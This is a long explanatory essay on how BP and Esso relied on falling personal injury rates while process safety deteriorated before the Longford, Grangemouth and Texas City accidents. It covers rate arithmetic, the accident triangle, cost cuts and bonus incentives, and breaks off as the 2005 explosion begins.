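# Falling personal injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters

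## Personal safety, process safety and how injury rates are calculated

Companies that refine oil, drill for it or make chemicals have long judged their safety by an injury rate, the number of people hurt at work per fixed number of hours worked. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, that rate was low and improving when the refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, BP's senior refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City before the explosion but held off because injury rates had improved. Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people on a day when visiting executives were marking the rig's long run without an injury that kept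 anyone off work. The injury rate could look good before both disasters partly because of what it counts.

### Two kinds of accident

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety by the kind of hazard involved. Personal safety is the prevention of accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety is the prevention of releases, fires, explosions and blowouts (uncontrolled flows of oil and gas from a well), which can kill many people at once. For example, propane from a split, corroded pipe can spread along the ground and ignite when it reaches a running engine.

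Personal and process hazards require different protections. The panel that BP set up after Texas City under former Secretary of State James Baker noted in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) that a personal hazard is usually close to the worker, who has at least nominal control over the protection against it. That protection is fairly simple: training, guards on machinery and protective equipment. Process safety depends on the design of the plant, inspection and maintenance, working alarms, and somebody checking how a change in one unit will affect the rest. A pipefitter can wear gloves and a harness but can do nothing about a relief valve that someone else should have tested two years ago. The 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, and personal precautions such as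 taking care on ladders would not have protected them.

Process accidents typically begin with a loss of containment, an unplanned escape of material from the pipes, vessels or well meant to hold it. Barriers are the equipment and procedures that stop a hazard from becoming an accident. When operators fill a tower with flammable liquid, for example, a gauge shows them the level. An alarm sounds if the level gets too high, in case they misread the gauge or it is faulty. If nobody responds and the pressure rises, a relief valve opens before the tower bursts. The valve sends the contents to a drum, which holds back the liquid and passes the vapour to a flare to be burned off. A disaster usually requires several barriers to fail together, so a plant can run for years with some of them out of order and nobody hurt.

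A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Kim Nibarger, a safety specialist for the United Steelworkers union, described one in testimony printed in the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The BP Texas City Disaster and Worker Safety* (2007). In April 2006, a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where Nibarger had worked, released about 27,000 pounds of propane and propylene after a seemingly small process change led to corrosion in a pipe. The gas did not ignite. Nibarger said that 98% of hydrocarbon releases never ignite but gave no source, so the figure is rough. If it is right, 49 releases do not ignite for every one that does, and those 49 do not raise the injury rate unless they hurt someone in another way.

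Carolyn Merritt, then the Board's chair, told the House Committee on Education and Labor that the federal process safety rule of 1992 required companies to log and investigate near misses. But the companies kept these records on their own premises and did not have to send them to the regulator, so outsiders had no national figures for comparing refineries by their near misses.

Safety can be measured with lagging or leading indicators. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as injuries, fires, or safety alarms that failed. Leading indicators, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection, measure whether barriers are working before anything goes wrong. Baker and colleagues caution that leading indicators are not perfectly predictive either, because equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

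The same event can be both a leading and a lagging indicator. The panel classed loss of containment as lagging because a pipe or valve has already failed by the time it happens. But a leak can also lead to a fire, so an increase in leaks from year to year is a warning. Injury rates are lagging indicators too, but they mostly measure slips, falls and strains. A change in the injury rate doesn't show whether a pipe wall is thinning unless falls and thinning pipes share a cause.

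### The arithmetic

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, requires most American employers of any size to keep a log of work injuries and illnesses. Broadly, an injury is "recordable" if it needs more than first aid. A cut that needs a sticking plaster stays off the log; a cut that needs stitches goes on it. Because a large site will have more injuries than a small one, employers scale the count to the hours that people worked:

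Recordable injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Lost-time injury rate = injuries that keep someone off work × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so the rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. Suppose the people at a site work 4 million hours in a year, roughly 2,000 full-time jobs, and 30 of them suffer recordable injuries. The rate is 30 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.5, and each further injury adds 0.05. Some companies and industry bodies use a base of one million hours, which would make the rate for the same site 7.5, so published rates can be compared directly only if they use the same base.

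BP called its lost-time rate "days away from work case frequency". If 8 of the 30 injuries at the example site kept someone off work, the lost-time rate is 0.4. This rate is easier to manipulate than the recordable rate. If a worker breaks a finger and comes in the next morning to do paperwork, the injury counts as recordable but not as lost-time, so a manager can lower the lost-time rate by finding injured workers light duties, without preventing any accidents.

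Neither formula accounts for severity beyond its threshold or for how bad an event could have been. The stitched cut and the lost arm therefore each count once, and the 27,000 pounds of gas at Anacortes are not counted at all.

### Deaths and contractors

Suppose an explosion kills 15 people at the example site. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the official US rate excludes deaths, so it stays at 1.5. Employers still had to report deaths to OSHA. BP calculated its rate in the same way, except that it counted each death as one injury. By BP's method, the 15 deaths raise the count from 30 to 45 and the rate from 1.5 to 2.25.

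BP's method is odd because it gives a death the same weight as an injury. If the site had cut its injuries from 30 to 15 over the year, and 15 people had then died in one afternoon with no one else hurt, it would have reported a rate of 1.5, the same as the year before.

In practice, injured survivors raise the rate far more than deaths do. If an explosion at the example site caused 180 recordable injuries, the number of people the Board counted as injured at Texas City, it would add 9.0 to the rate, six times the previous year's figure. A disaster therefore raises the injury rate sharply once it has happened, but adds nothing to it in the years before, while the barriers are wearing out.

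All 15 people killed at Texas City were contractors, so their deaths may not belong in the site's injury count. Under OSHA's record-keeping rules of the time, an employer logged injuries to the people whose work it supervised day to day, whether or not they were on its payroll. A contracting firm that supervised its own crew logged that crew's injuries.

Red Cavaney, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, gave the House Committee on Education and Labor a similar account from the refiners' side. He said that companies reported contractors who helped run a refinery in the same category as its employees, and contractors who came in for construction or a turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance) in a different one. The government required this, he said, and the industry had no control over it.

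This matters a good deal at refineries because turnarounds and construction bring in many outside workers to do hazardous jobs. If the contracting firms were supervising their own people at Texas City, as is usual in a turnaround, the official rules excluded the 15 deaths from the refinery's own rate both because they were deaths and because the victims worked for other employers. The rise of 0.75 under BP's method applies only if the company chooses to count contractors, in which case it must also add their hours to the denominator. Nibarger complained at the hearing that contractors' deaths tend to go unnoticed because nobody connects them with the company that owns the plant.

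### Why managers trusted the rate

Despite its many flaws, the injury rate had advantages as a measure for running a company. The first was that companies had to collect the data anyway. OSHA required them to record injuries but required nothing comparable for leaks or failed alarms. For that reason, Baker and colleagues were not surprised that companies relied too heavily on injury rates, and they thought BP was far from alone in doing so.

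Injury rates could also be compared between sites and companies. American employers used OSHA's definition of a recordable injury, and OSHA's version of the rate has a fixed base of 200,000 hours, so a board of directors could compare one American refinery with another, or with a competitor's. Cavaney told the House Committee on Education and Labor that the industry's rate of non-fatal incidents was only about 25% of the average for manufacturing, and that almost the first thing a visitor sees at any refinery is a large sign about its incident rate. Process safety had no such common measure. Even BP's own refineries counted overdue pipe inspections differently. At the end of 2005 the Toledo refinery reported 1,803 and the Carson refinery about 360, but Toledo was counting individual points on the pipes where inspectors measure wall thickness, and Carson was counting whole piping systems,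 each with many such points, so the two numbers give almost no indication of which refinery was further behind.

Merritt testified that OSHA, too, had relied on injury rates, for years aiming its inspections at workplaces where they were high. A manager who lowered the injury rate was therefore doing what the regulator appeared to want. Between 1995 and 2005, federal OSHA carried out nine comprehensive planned inspections for process safety in the whole country, none at a refinery.

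Unlike explosions, injuries also happen often enough to show a trend. At the example site, with 30 injuries a year, chance alone would typically move the count by five or six in either direction (the square root of 30) if injuries occur independently. The rate would then vary between about 1.2 and 1.8 even if the underlying danger stayed the same. A fall from 1.5 to 0.8 would be very unlikely to be luck, and a manager could see it within a year and reward the people responsible.

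A plant that can expect one major explosion every 30 years has about an 85% chance of getting through any five years without one. If the plant deteriorates until the risk doubles, to one explosion every 15 years, that chance is still about 72%. A manager can therefore tell very little from five years without an explosion about whether the risk has doubled. Baker and colleagues likewise noted that time without a process accident does not show that all is well and can breed complacency.

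These are decent reasons to trust the rate as a measure of injuries. A manager who uses it to measure the risk of explosion is also assuming that the rates of small and large accidents rise and fall together. Safety professionals had been teaching a version of this idea since 1931.

### The accident triangle

Herbert William Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, where he had access to many accident claims. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle, with the no-injury accidents at the base and the major injury at the top. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was serious enough to be reported to an insurer or a compensation board, so a broken leg would qualify. Later versions of the triangle often put a death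 at the top instead.

The idea that minor and serious injuries share causes is plausible for many everyday accidents. When many people slip on the same wet step, most grab the rail, a few bruise an elbow, and one breaks a hip. Luck determines how badly each person is hurt. Heinrich concluded that employers should try to prevent the slips, which are far more numerous and have the same cause, rather than wait for a serious injury. He also attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by people, 10% to unsafe physical or mechanical conditions, and 2% to unpreventable causes. An employer who accepted those shares would focus mainly on workers' behavior.

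Frank Bird, at the Insurance Company of North America, returned to the question in 1969 with much more data, about 1.75 million accidents that 297 companies had reported. For every serious injury, he found about 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that damaged property. He also estimated 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage from interviews with workers, since companies seldom had written records of them. His ratio of 1 to 10 to 30 to 600 differs from Heinrich's, which had 29 minor injuries for each major one, but the two men used different categories. The practical message was that if the ratio stays roughly fixed, whatever the exact figures, an employer who halves the minor injuries can expect to halve the serious ones.

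The accident triangle and the common-cause hypothesis are separate claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The triangle holds that minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths occur in roughly fixed ratios. The common-cause hypothesis holds that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that preventing the first prevents the second. Anyone who uses the triangle to justify preventing minor injuries as a way of preventing deaths is relying on this hypothesis. For example, a refinery might put in handrails and better boots and cut its falls from 20 a year to 5, while its pipes go on corroding as before. If falls and explosions have separate causes, an explosion is as likely as it was before, and the triangle has a narrower base under the same tip. The old ratio, though accurate for the refinery's past, could not have predicted what the handrails would achieve.

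The argument that personal injuries and process accidents have a common cause is that both depend on management. A supervisor who lets people skip the harness probably also lets them skip steps in the start-up procedure. A company that leaves a stair unrepaired may be leaving a valve unrepaired for the same reasons, such as too few staff, too little money or a lack of checks. On this view, the injury rate reflects how well managers run the site, and a well-run site has fewer accidents of every size.

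Baker and colleagues accepted much of this. They believed that most accidents, personal and process alike, have their root causes in deficiencies in the systems a facility uses to prevent them. They also believed that an effective system for personal safety does not ensure an effective one for process safety. These beliefs are compatible because a company can have separate staff, budgets and targets for ladders and vehicles and for relief valves and pipe walls, and can look after the first group while neglecting the second. The common-cause hypothesis requires the stronger claim that the same managers' habits govern both, so that managers who neglected the valves would sooner or later have more cuts and falls too. If that were true, the injury rate would give a plant manager monthly evidence about the risk of an explosion, which the plant might have once in thirty years, and a falling rate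 would be a good reason to worry less about one.

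## Warnings from Longford and Grangemouth, 1998 to 2003

Employees of Esso Australia, a subsidiary of Exxon, had worked nearly 13 million hours over almost five years without a lost-time injury, according to Smith (1997) in the industry's *APPEA Journal*. A company with a lost-time rate of 0.4 would have had about 26 such injuries in that many hours. Esso was producing oil and gas from 18 offshore platforms and two onshore sites, and it encouraged its workers to regard every injury as preventable, including those that needed only first aid. About a year later, on 25 September 1998, its gas plant at Longford, Victoria, exploded, killing two employees and injuring eight other people.

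### Longford

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, gave evidence to the Royal Commission that investigated the accident. He wrote a book about it, *Lessons from Longford* (2000), and summarized the sequence of events in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (2003). A valve had been out of order for two weeks, so operators were controlling the flow by hand through a bypass. They set the bypass wrongly, and liquid spilled into other parts of the system and eventually stopped the pumps that circulated warm oil. Without the oil, a metal heat exchanger became cold enough to turn brittle. When the operators restarted the flow of warm oil, the exchanger cracked, and a large volume of gas escaped and ignited.

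The fires burned for two days. Pipes connected the plant to two others on the site, so those had to shut down too, and Victoria had no other gas supplier. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, in *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, estimates that the shutdown affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

Hopkins argued in his book that a lost-time injury rate measures only how well a company manages minor hazards, because explosions are too rare to affect the rate in an ordinary year. He also thought that companies focus on what they measure and neglect the rest, so a company that concentrates on injuries can become complacent about explosions.

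Esso's record alone shows only that a company with a very low injury rate can still have an explosion. That is consistent with the common-cause hypothesis, since explosions could still be rarer at companies with few injuries, and Esso could have been unlucky. Hopkins went further and argued that Esso's focus on lost-time injuries had helped to cause the explosion in two ways.

At Longford, Esso gave priority to repairing safety-critical equipment, but it judged what was critical by whether a breakdown might make somebody slip, trip or fall. A broken valve was unlikely to do that, so it waited for repair while operators worked the bypass by hand.

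The second was through incident reporting. A month before the explosion, the plant lost its flow of warm oil, and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nothing broke. Esso's staff used the reporting system for events that had caused or might have caused a lost-time injury, and nobody entered this one. Hopkins believes that a report would have led to an investigation, then to a procedure for handling a loss of warm oil and training in it. Operators with that training would not have restarted the flow.

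Hopkins accepts that these claims about what would have happened otherwise can only be probable. He also found several other causes. To save money, Esso had withdrawn its engineers from the site in 1992, and it had indefinitely postponed a systematic study of the plant's hazards. Esso itself blamed the operators and denied that any organisational failure had contributed. The Royal Commission concluded that the "real causes" were a lack of training and procedures for the loss of warm oil. This fits Hopkins's second argument, because he thinks a report of the icy pipes would have led to that training.

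Hopkins's paper "The limits of lost time injury frequency rates" raised doubts about the lost-time rate before the Longford accident. It appeared in *OHS Positive Performance Indicators* (1994), a collection by Shaw, Hopkins and colleagues. Boards at Longford showed the number of days since the last lost-time injury, according to Green Left's account of Hopkins's evidence, *Lessons of the Longford gas explosion*. In *The Long View on Longford* (2018), Hopkins told the Institution of Chemical Engineers that one of the accident's main consequences was widespread recognition that companies needed to manage process safety separately from personal safety. BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland was not yet doing this well in the spring of 2000.

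### Grangemouth

BP's Grangemouth complex combined an oil refinery, chemical plants and the end of a North Sea pipeline, with a public road running through the middle. It had three serious incidents in less than two weeks, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, described in its *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth* (2003).

The first was a power failure on 29 May 2000. Somebody digging a trench had damaged an underground cable, which later failed. The nearest circuit breaker should have isolated the fault, but small plastic inserts, of a kind BP used when testing its relays, had disabled it. Two breakers elsewhere tripped instead and cut power to much of the site, including the refinery.

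The power cut also stopped some drainage pumps, and water flooded a tunnel that carried steam pipes under the road. To inspect the pipes safely, workers closed a steam trap, which drains water from a steam line, and nobody reopened it. Water built up in the line, and on 7 June a pocket of trapped steam collapsed, causing a pressure surge that burst the pipe. Steam and debris blew across the road, which stayed closed for two weeks. The only person hurt was a member of the public 300 metres away, who tripped over their dog and injured their ribs.

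On 10 June, operators were restarting the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, when a pipe joint failed. Escaping hydrocarbons formed a vapour cloud that caught fire and burned for about seven hours. The joint dated from the 1950s and was the wrong type, but insulation hid it. Later changes to the pipework left it without enough support. Modifications in the late 1990s made the unit less reliable, so operators had to stop and start it more often, and the repeated stress probably cracked the joint.

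HSE reported no injuries to workers in any of the three incidents, so they would have added nothing to the site's injury rate. HSE thought only luck had prevented deaths or serious injuries. Two BP companies pleaded guilty to safety offences over the steam pipe and the fire, and in January 2002 a court fined them a total of £1 million.

HSE also sent specialists to interview people at every level of the complex about how BP managed safety. They found that people were more optimistic about safety than other indicators might have justified. BP had reduced personal injuries to a very low level, which HSE called a "real and commendable success", but had not adequately distinguished this from success in process safety. BP had made incorrect assumptions based on its lost-time rate and had no key indicators for loss of containment. HSE concluded that BP had therefore not adequately measured its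 potential for a major accident, and said it had found similar tendencies at comparable companies. Ian Travers, a senior HSE official, noted in *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries* (2025) that Grangemouth's management system had also discouraged people from reporting bad news.

BP agreed with HSE, acknowledging in their discussions that its own injury rate, days away from work case frequency, "can obscure other factors, and provide a false sense of security" when the trend is improving. Hopkins had made a similar point about Esso.

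In 2004 Broadribb and two colleagues, all senior process safety engineers at BP, published an article on Grangemouth. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City. They warned that injury measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety, and advised companies to develop indicators that would give early warning of major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later quoted the article at length.

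HSE found no evidence that underinvestment or staff cuts contributed to the incidents, and BP showed that it had invested more at Grangemouth than the industry norm. Broadribb and colleagues nevertheless thought that BP had unofficially sacrificed safety to cut costs. Targets in managers' performance contracts added to the pressure to cut costs, which discouraged staff from asking the right questions until "eventually staff stopped asking". These accounts could both be right, because a site can spend heavily on new equipment while skimping on routine checks of the old. HSE also found that the refinery favoured capital projects and repairs over long-term reviews of its existing plant.

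### What BP did next

In October 2000 John Browne, BP's chief executive, told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn from Grangemouth. *Lessons from Grangemouth* (Macnaughton and Watson, 2004), written by two process safety specialists at BP, describes how the site changed. In September 2000 the site set up a committee for process safety alone, because it thought the subject too different from personal safety for one committee to handle both. After about 18 months it became clear that the committee had leading technical experts but was too remote from senior line managers to make effective decisions. The site reorganised it around people who had the responsibility or the resources to make changes.

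By 2003 the site had ten main safety measures, and the injury rate was only one of them. Two others, overdue inspections and leaks from failed equipment, were in its performance contract with BP. Leaks of hazardous fluids fell considerably from the start of 2002. When they seemed to be levelling off at the end of 2003, the committee asked the inspectors what was causing the remaining leaks. Most came from metal fatigue in narrow pipes and corrosion under insulation, problems that a lost-time injury rate would not have revealed. The committee asked the engineers for plans to deal with both.

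Macnaughton and Watson were reporting on their own employer, and the leak count excluded leaks from seals and flanges (the bolted joints between pipes). Most of the leaks it included were pinholes. The numbers therefore don't establish how much the risk of a major fire fell, but they show that a refinery could measure the condition of its pipes and act on the results within about three years of the incidents.

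BP's headquarters did much less. In February 2001 HSE recommended that the whole BP group develop measures for major accident hazards, and BP planned two new ones in response. In mid-2003 the group's safety staff told the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee that these would be the number of loss of containment incidents and the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue. The staff had reviewed BP's records of major incidents and serious near misses, and thought the condition of its plants needed continuing attention. They promised to report both measures openly for each part of the business.

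The next annual report to the committee contained neither figure, as Baker and colleagues found when they examined it after Texas City. Its section on personal safety gave the injury rates as usual. The report's only information on the condition of plant and equipment was the numbers of major incidents and serious near misses.

BP could have obtained at least some of the figures, because its American refineries were already counting leaks and overdue inspections, though not consistently. At Texas City, for example, loss of containment incidents rose every year from 2002 to 2004. But managers above the refineries appear to have combined much of the data before passing it up, which made trends at a single refinery harder to see. BP also left both measures out of its refinery managers' performance contracts, which helped determine their annual bonuses. Its company-wide safety policy did not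 require either measure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the policy required the refining business to report deaths, injuries, illnesses, spills and chemical releases, but no explicit measures of process safety.

BP had also issued a process safety standard for all its operations in May 2001, partly in response to Grangemouth. Texas City reviewed the standard, decided that its existing programme covered everything required, and changed nothing. In 2004 BP's internal auditors warned that the refining and marketing business relied too much on measures of outcomes and was reacting to problems instead of preventing them. Its managers agreed that relying exclusively on lagging indicators was "not appropriate".

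By 2004, people at BP had accepted the lesson in discussions with a regulator, in a journal article and in response to an internal audit. However, the Board found that a number of managers, including executives, had little awareness or understanding of the lessons from Grangemouth. The engineers who did understand them could publish an article, but they did not decide what the committee of BP's board read each year or set the criteria for refinery managers' bonuses.

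At Grangemouth, by contrast, people who controlled budgets and had authority over staff had taken charge of the new measures. They were also under strong outside pressure to keep going, because the site had just been prosecuted and HSE was checking its progress against a five-year inspection plan. HSE had no power over a refinery in Texas. The board's committee began monitoring overdue inspections and uncontrolled releases in 2006, the year after the Texas City explosion.

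## What BP measured at Texas City, 2002 to March 2005

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1998. It was BP's largest refinery and the third largest in the United States. In 2002 a new site director thought its infrastructure and equipment were "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which executives in London also saw. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the study team rated personal safety as excellent but found many overdue inspections. The team was also seriously concerned about a major incident, because the refinery had released hydrocarbons more than 80 times in 2000 and 2001.

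### Two safety records

Over the next two years BP's auditors and managers kept praising personal safety at Texas City, while most of the refinery's process safety figures got worse. The table shows both records. The action items in the last row are tasks, such as replacing a faulty valve, that the site had agreed to do after an audit, hazard review or accident investigation.

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
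|---|---|---|---|
| Personal safety, as people at BP described it | Excellent (internal study) | Strong (internal audit) | "Best ever" recordable injury rate (site managers, July) |
| Reported losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% | – | 79% |

The figures for leaks and inspections come from Baker and colleagues, and the rest of the table from the CSB. Bill Hoyle, a retired CSB investigations manager who was then advising the United Steelworkers, said in Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that Texas City had a very low recordable injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles".

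Good injury records were common in the industry, so a low injury rate did little to distinguish a safe plant from a dangerous one. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *US refiners, petchem producers improve safety performance in 2004*, 246 plants reported to the refiners' trade association that year, and 138 plants had no lost-workday incidents.

Reported leaks rose by 52% in two years, from about one a day to five every three days. Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, since a site that encourages operators to report every drip will appear to leak more. The count also depends on the definition of a leak. The study team counted just over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, while the refinery logged 399 losses of containment in 2002 alone. But mechanical availability, a measure of how much of the time equipment is fit to run, does not depend on leak reporting, and it also worsened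 between 2002 and 2004, when the refinery ranked 79th of 82 American refineries. The plant was probably deteriorating, though perhaps less than the 52% rise in leaks suggests.

The number of overdue inspections fell by 15% over the two years, although it rose again in 2004. This is the best evidence in the table that the refinery was improving in some respects. But the count gives an overdue inspection of a drain line the same weight as one of a furnace pipe. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining the outlet pipes of a furnace in one of the process units, and nobody did. Workers later found that part of the piping was too thin, but the unit's maintenance shutdown was nearly over, and managers restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. It ruptured in March 2004, and the fire caused $30 million of damage.

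By August 2004, process accidents at Texas City had cost $136 million that year, over 90% of such losses across all of BP's refineries. A few bad accidents can dominate a single year, so the refinery's five-year share of 45% is more informative. Texas City was BP's largest refinery and would have had a large share in any case, but 45% is still a lot for one site.

Three people died at the refinery in 2004. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower during a turnaround. In September three workers opened a pipe they believed was isolated, and hot water and steam fatally burned two of them. In July, between the two accidents, site managers reported the "best ever" injury rate. The official rate excludes deaths, and under BP's method three deaths would have added only 0.15 to the rate at a site with 2,000 full-time jobs. The injury rate was meant to measure personal safety accidents such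 as the fall, but it did not reflect even a fatal one.

### Budget cuts

After reading the 2002 study, BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had got into "such a poor state". A second team blamed a decade of falling maintenance spending. Capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. Amoco had made most of these cuts, but BP added to them. In 1999 BP's chief executive, Browne, told the merged company's business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in one year.

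The site cut spending on turnarounds, inspection staff, maintenance staff, fire drills, safety committee meetings and training. The central training staff shrank from 28 people in 1998 to 8 in 2004. In the control room for the unit that later exploded, one operator took over a job that two had done. Few of these cuts would soon cause slips or falls, so managers could make them without seeing the injury rate rise.

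The 2002 study team recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Most of it was for infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks, with no specific sum for the process units, where the refinery heats flammable liquids under pressure. Two months later the vice president for refining warned that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the West Plant, where the explosion later happened, told supervisors not to compromise safety but also not to run any new training courses. In a maintenance review the next year, the West Plant scored below the minimum acceptable level on 22 of 24 elements.

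Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The increase also made the refinery look wasteful. BP compared its refineries with competitors using data from a consultancy, Solomon Associates, which measured costs, staffing and availability but had no specific measure of process safety. The data showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 its managers therefore adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%. A cost comparison alone cannot show whether a plant spends more because it is wasteful or because it is old and often breaks down.

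In late 2004 BP's refining leaders ordered another 25% cut, this time to the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager argued that the plant was in too poor a condition for the cut and won back less than half of the money. Baker and colleagues did not find enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. But managers at several levels continued to cut budgets after seeing written warnings that earlier cuts had damaged the plant.

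### Bonuses and contracts

In BP's performance contracts for managers, financial results and cost reduction had the most weight. Health, safety and environmental measures typically had less than 20% of the weight. The safety measures were deaths, lost-time injuries, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents.

The refinery also had a bonus scheme, and refining executives in London approved the payouts. Half of the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the scheme was the recordable injury rate. If a manager postponed replacing a corroded pipe, the saving would help the cost half of the bonus, and the safety score would stay the same unless the pipe failed and hurt somebody that year.

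A manager and four coordinators at the refinery measured process safety by tracking equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the closure of action items, but by 2004 none of these figures affected anyone's pay. Action-item closure had counted towards bonuses in 2002, when the site closed 95% of its items against a target of 90%. BP removed the measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The site closed 79% of its items in 2004, and the process safety manager said the rate had fallen since the change.

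This comparison covers only two years at one site, and other things changed too. Budgets were tight, and the 2004 accidents gave the same staff new action items. But the fall is what one would expect if people put their effort into whatever affects their pay. The earlier 95% may also have made the site look better than it was, because a bonus for closing items rewards people for marking them complete whether or not the hazard has been fixed. At the end of 2004, consultants found that the refinery was at high risk of a "check the box" mentality, in which people ticked off a task and forgot about the hazard behind it.

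The site closed even fewer of the items from investigations of process accidents and near misses. By the end of 2004 it had completed 33% of them, and 31% in the unit that exploded three months later.

The refinery put much more effort into watching its workers. In a 2001 presentation, managers had warned that somebody would be killed within three or four years unless safety improved significantly. They attributed 90% of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts, close to Heinrich's 88%, and asked more workers to join a programme in which observers watched people at work and gave immediate feedback. Managers greatly expanded the programme in 2004, and observers reported 48,000 observations that year. The programme may well have prevented injuries, but observers did not typically look at the condition of the plant or at managers' decisions, so BP would learn little from their reports about equipment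 faults such as a broken level gauge.

### Warnings from July 2004 to March 2005

BP's chief executive for refining and marketing visited Texas City in July 2004. The site's managers presented their "best ever" injury rate and a plan to improve how people controlled hazardous work, but they had no plan for process safety. They told the chief executive that equipment failures had been costly and had put the refinery behind its reliability target. They also said they were choosing to rely on people and procedures where possible instead of buying new hardware, and acknowledged that this left staff with a "shrinking margin for human error".

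In August the site's process safety manager showed other managers the $136 million figure. The manager also explained that process safety was easy to ignore because serious accidents were so infrequent that people lost their sense of urgency. In September, a presentation on process safety to BP's refining leaders put Texas City in the high-risk category.

After the two workers died of burns that month, the refinery's manager met senior executives and showed them pictures of the people killed that year. The presentation described the problem mainly as workers following rules casually and tolerating too much personal risk. It proposed two existing programmes as remedies, one to enforce the site's rules and another to ensure that managers punished wilful violations. Yet the manager had found in a review of the September accident that the workers had followed established procedures and broken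 no work rules, so stricter enforcement would not have saved them. A valve was leaking behind another valve that hid the danger, and the pipe had no means of checking whether it was safe to open.

In November managers gathered all the site's supervisors for a presentation called "Safety Reality". One slide read "Texas City is not a safe place to work", and the presentation included photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. The managers said the site had to get much better at controlling process risks, but the actions they listed again emphasised following work rules.

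In its report for 2004 to BP's group chief executive, the refining and marketing division described "real advancements" in health, safety, security and environmental performance but did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City or the three deaths.

The refinery's manager had asked the Telos Group, a safety culture consultancy, for the "brutal facts" about the site. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported its findings in January 2005. Its consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophic accidents among the people working closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about explosions.

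Telos suggested that managers watched personal safety closely because injuries counted for or against them while they were in the job. They could more easily put off spending on the condition of the equipment, since the consequences might come later, when somebody else was in charge. The site's managers seldom stayed long, and the consultants had never seen so many changes of leadership and reorganisations in so short a time.

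The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to two BP vice presidents in February 2005. They also presented the three deaths, the poor record on action items and a D grade for mechanical availability, and asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget. That month, the site's health and safety manager wrote in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The site's 2005 safety plan, dated 15 March, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

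On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised the Telos report for the supervisors. In the same summary, the manager told them that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made a record profit of more than $1 billion in 2004. The manager also thanked them for safety efforts that had led BP's vice president for refining to raise the site's bonus scores.

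BP's vice president for health and safety in refining later told investigators that improving injury rates had kept executives from intervening further. This is the most direct evidence that the injury rate affected a decision about the plant, but it is one person's recollection after a disaster, and cost may have been another reason not to intervene. By February, at least two vice presidents had also seen a good deal of evidence about the state of the equipment, so a lack of measurements was only part of BP's difficulty. Executives had both good and bad news about safety at Texas City, and they had put the injury rate, which was the good news, in their managers' contracts.

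The reported injury rate may also have been too low. The same 2005 plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Employees told Telos that they felt blamed when they were hurt, and that investigators were too quick to stop at operator error. The BP team that investigated the March 2004 furnace fire had concluded that bad news was "not encouraged" and that the site's incentives might lead people to hide mistakes.

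Nobody has established how many injuries went unreported, and a broken arm is much harder to hide than a near miss. But an employee who reported an injury risked blame and raised the injury rate, the only safety measure in the bonus formula. Fear of blame would also have kept some leaks out of the records, so better reporting is less likely to explain the whole rise in recorded leaks to 607.

### The explosion

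On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting the isomerization unit, which boosts the octane of gasoline. They had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. One operator ran the control board, although a hazard review had recommended two for every start-up. No supervisor with experience of the unit was there.

The unit's raffinate splitter, a distillation tower, had a level gauge, an alarm, relief valves and a drum, but no flare. The accident got past each of these barriers in that order.

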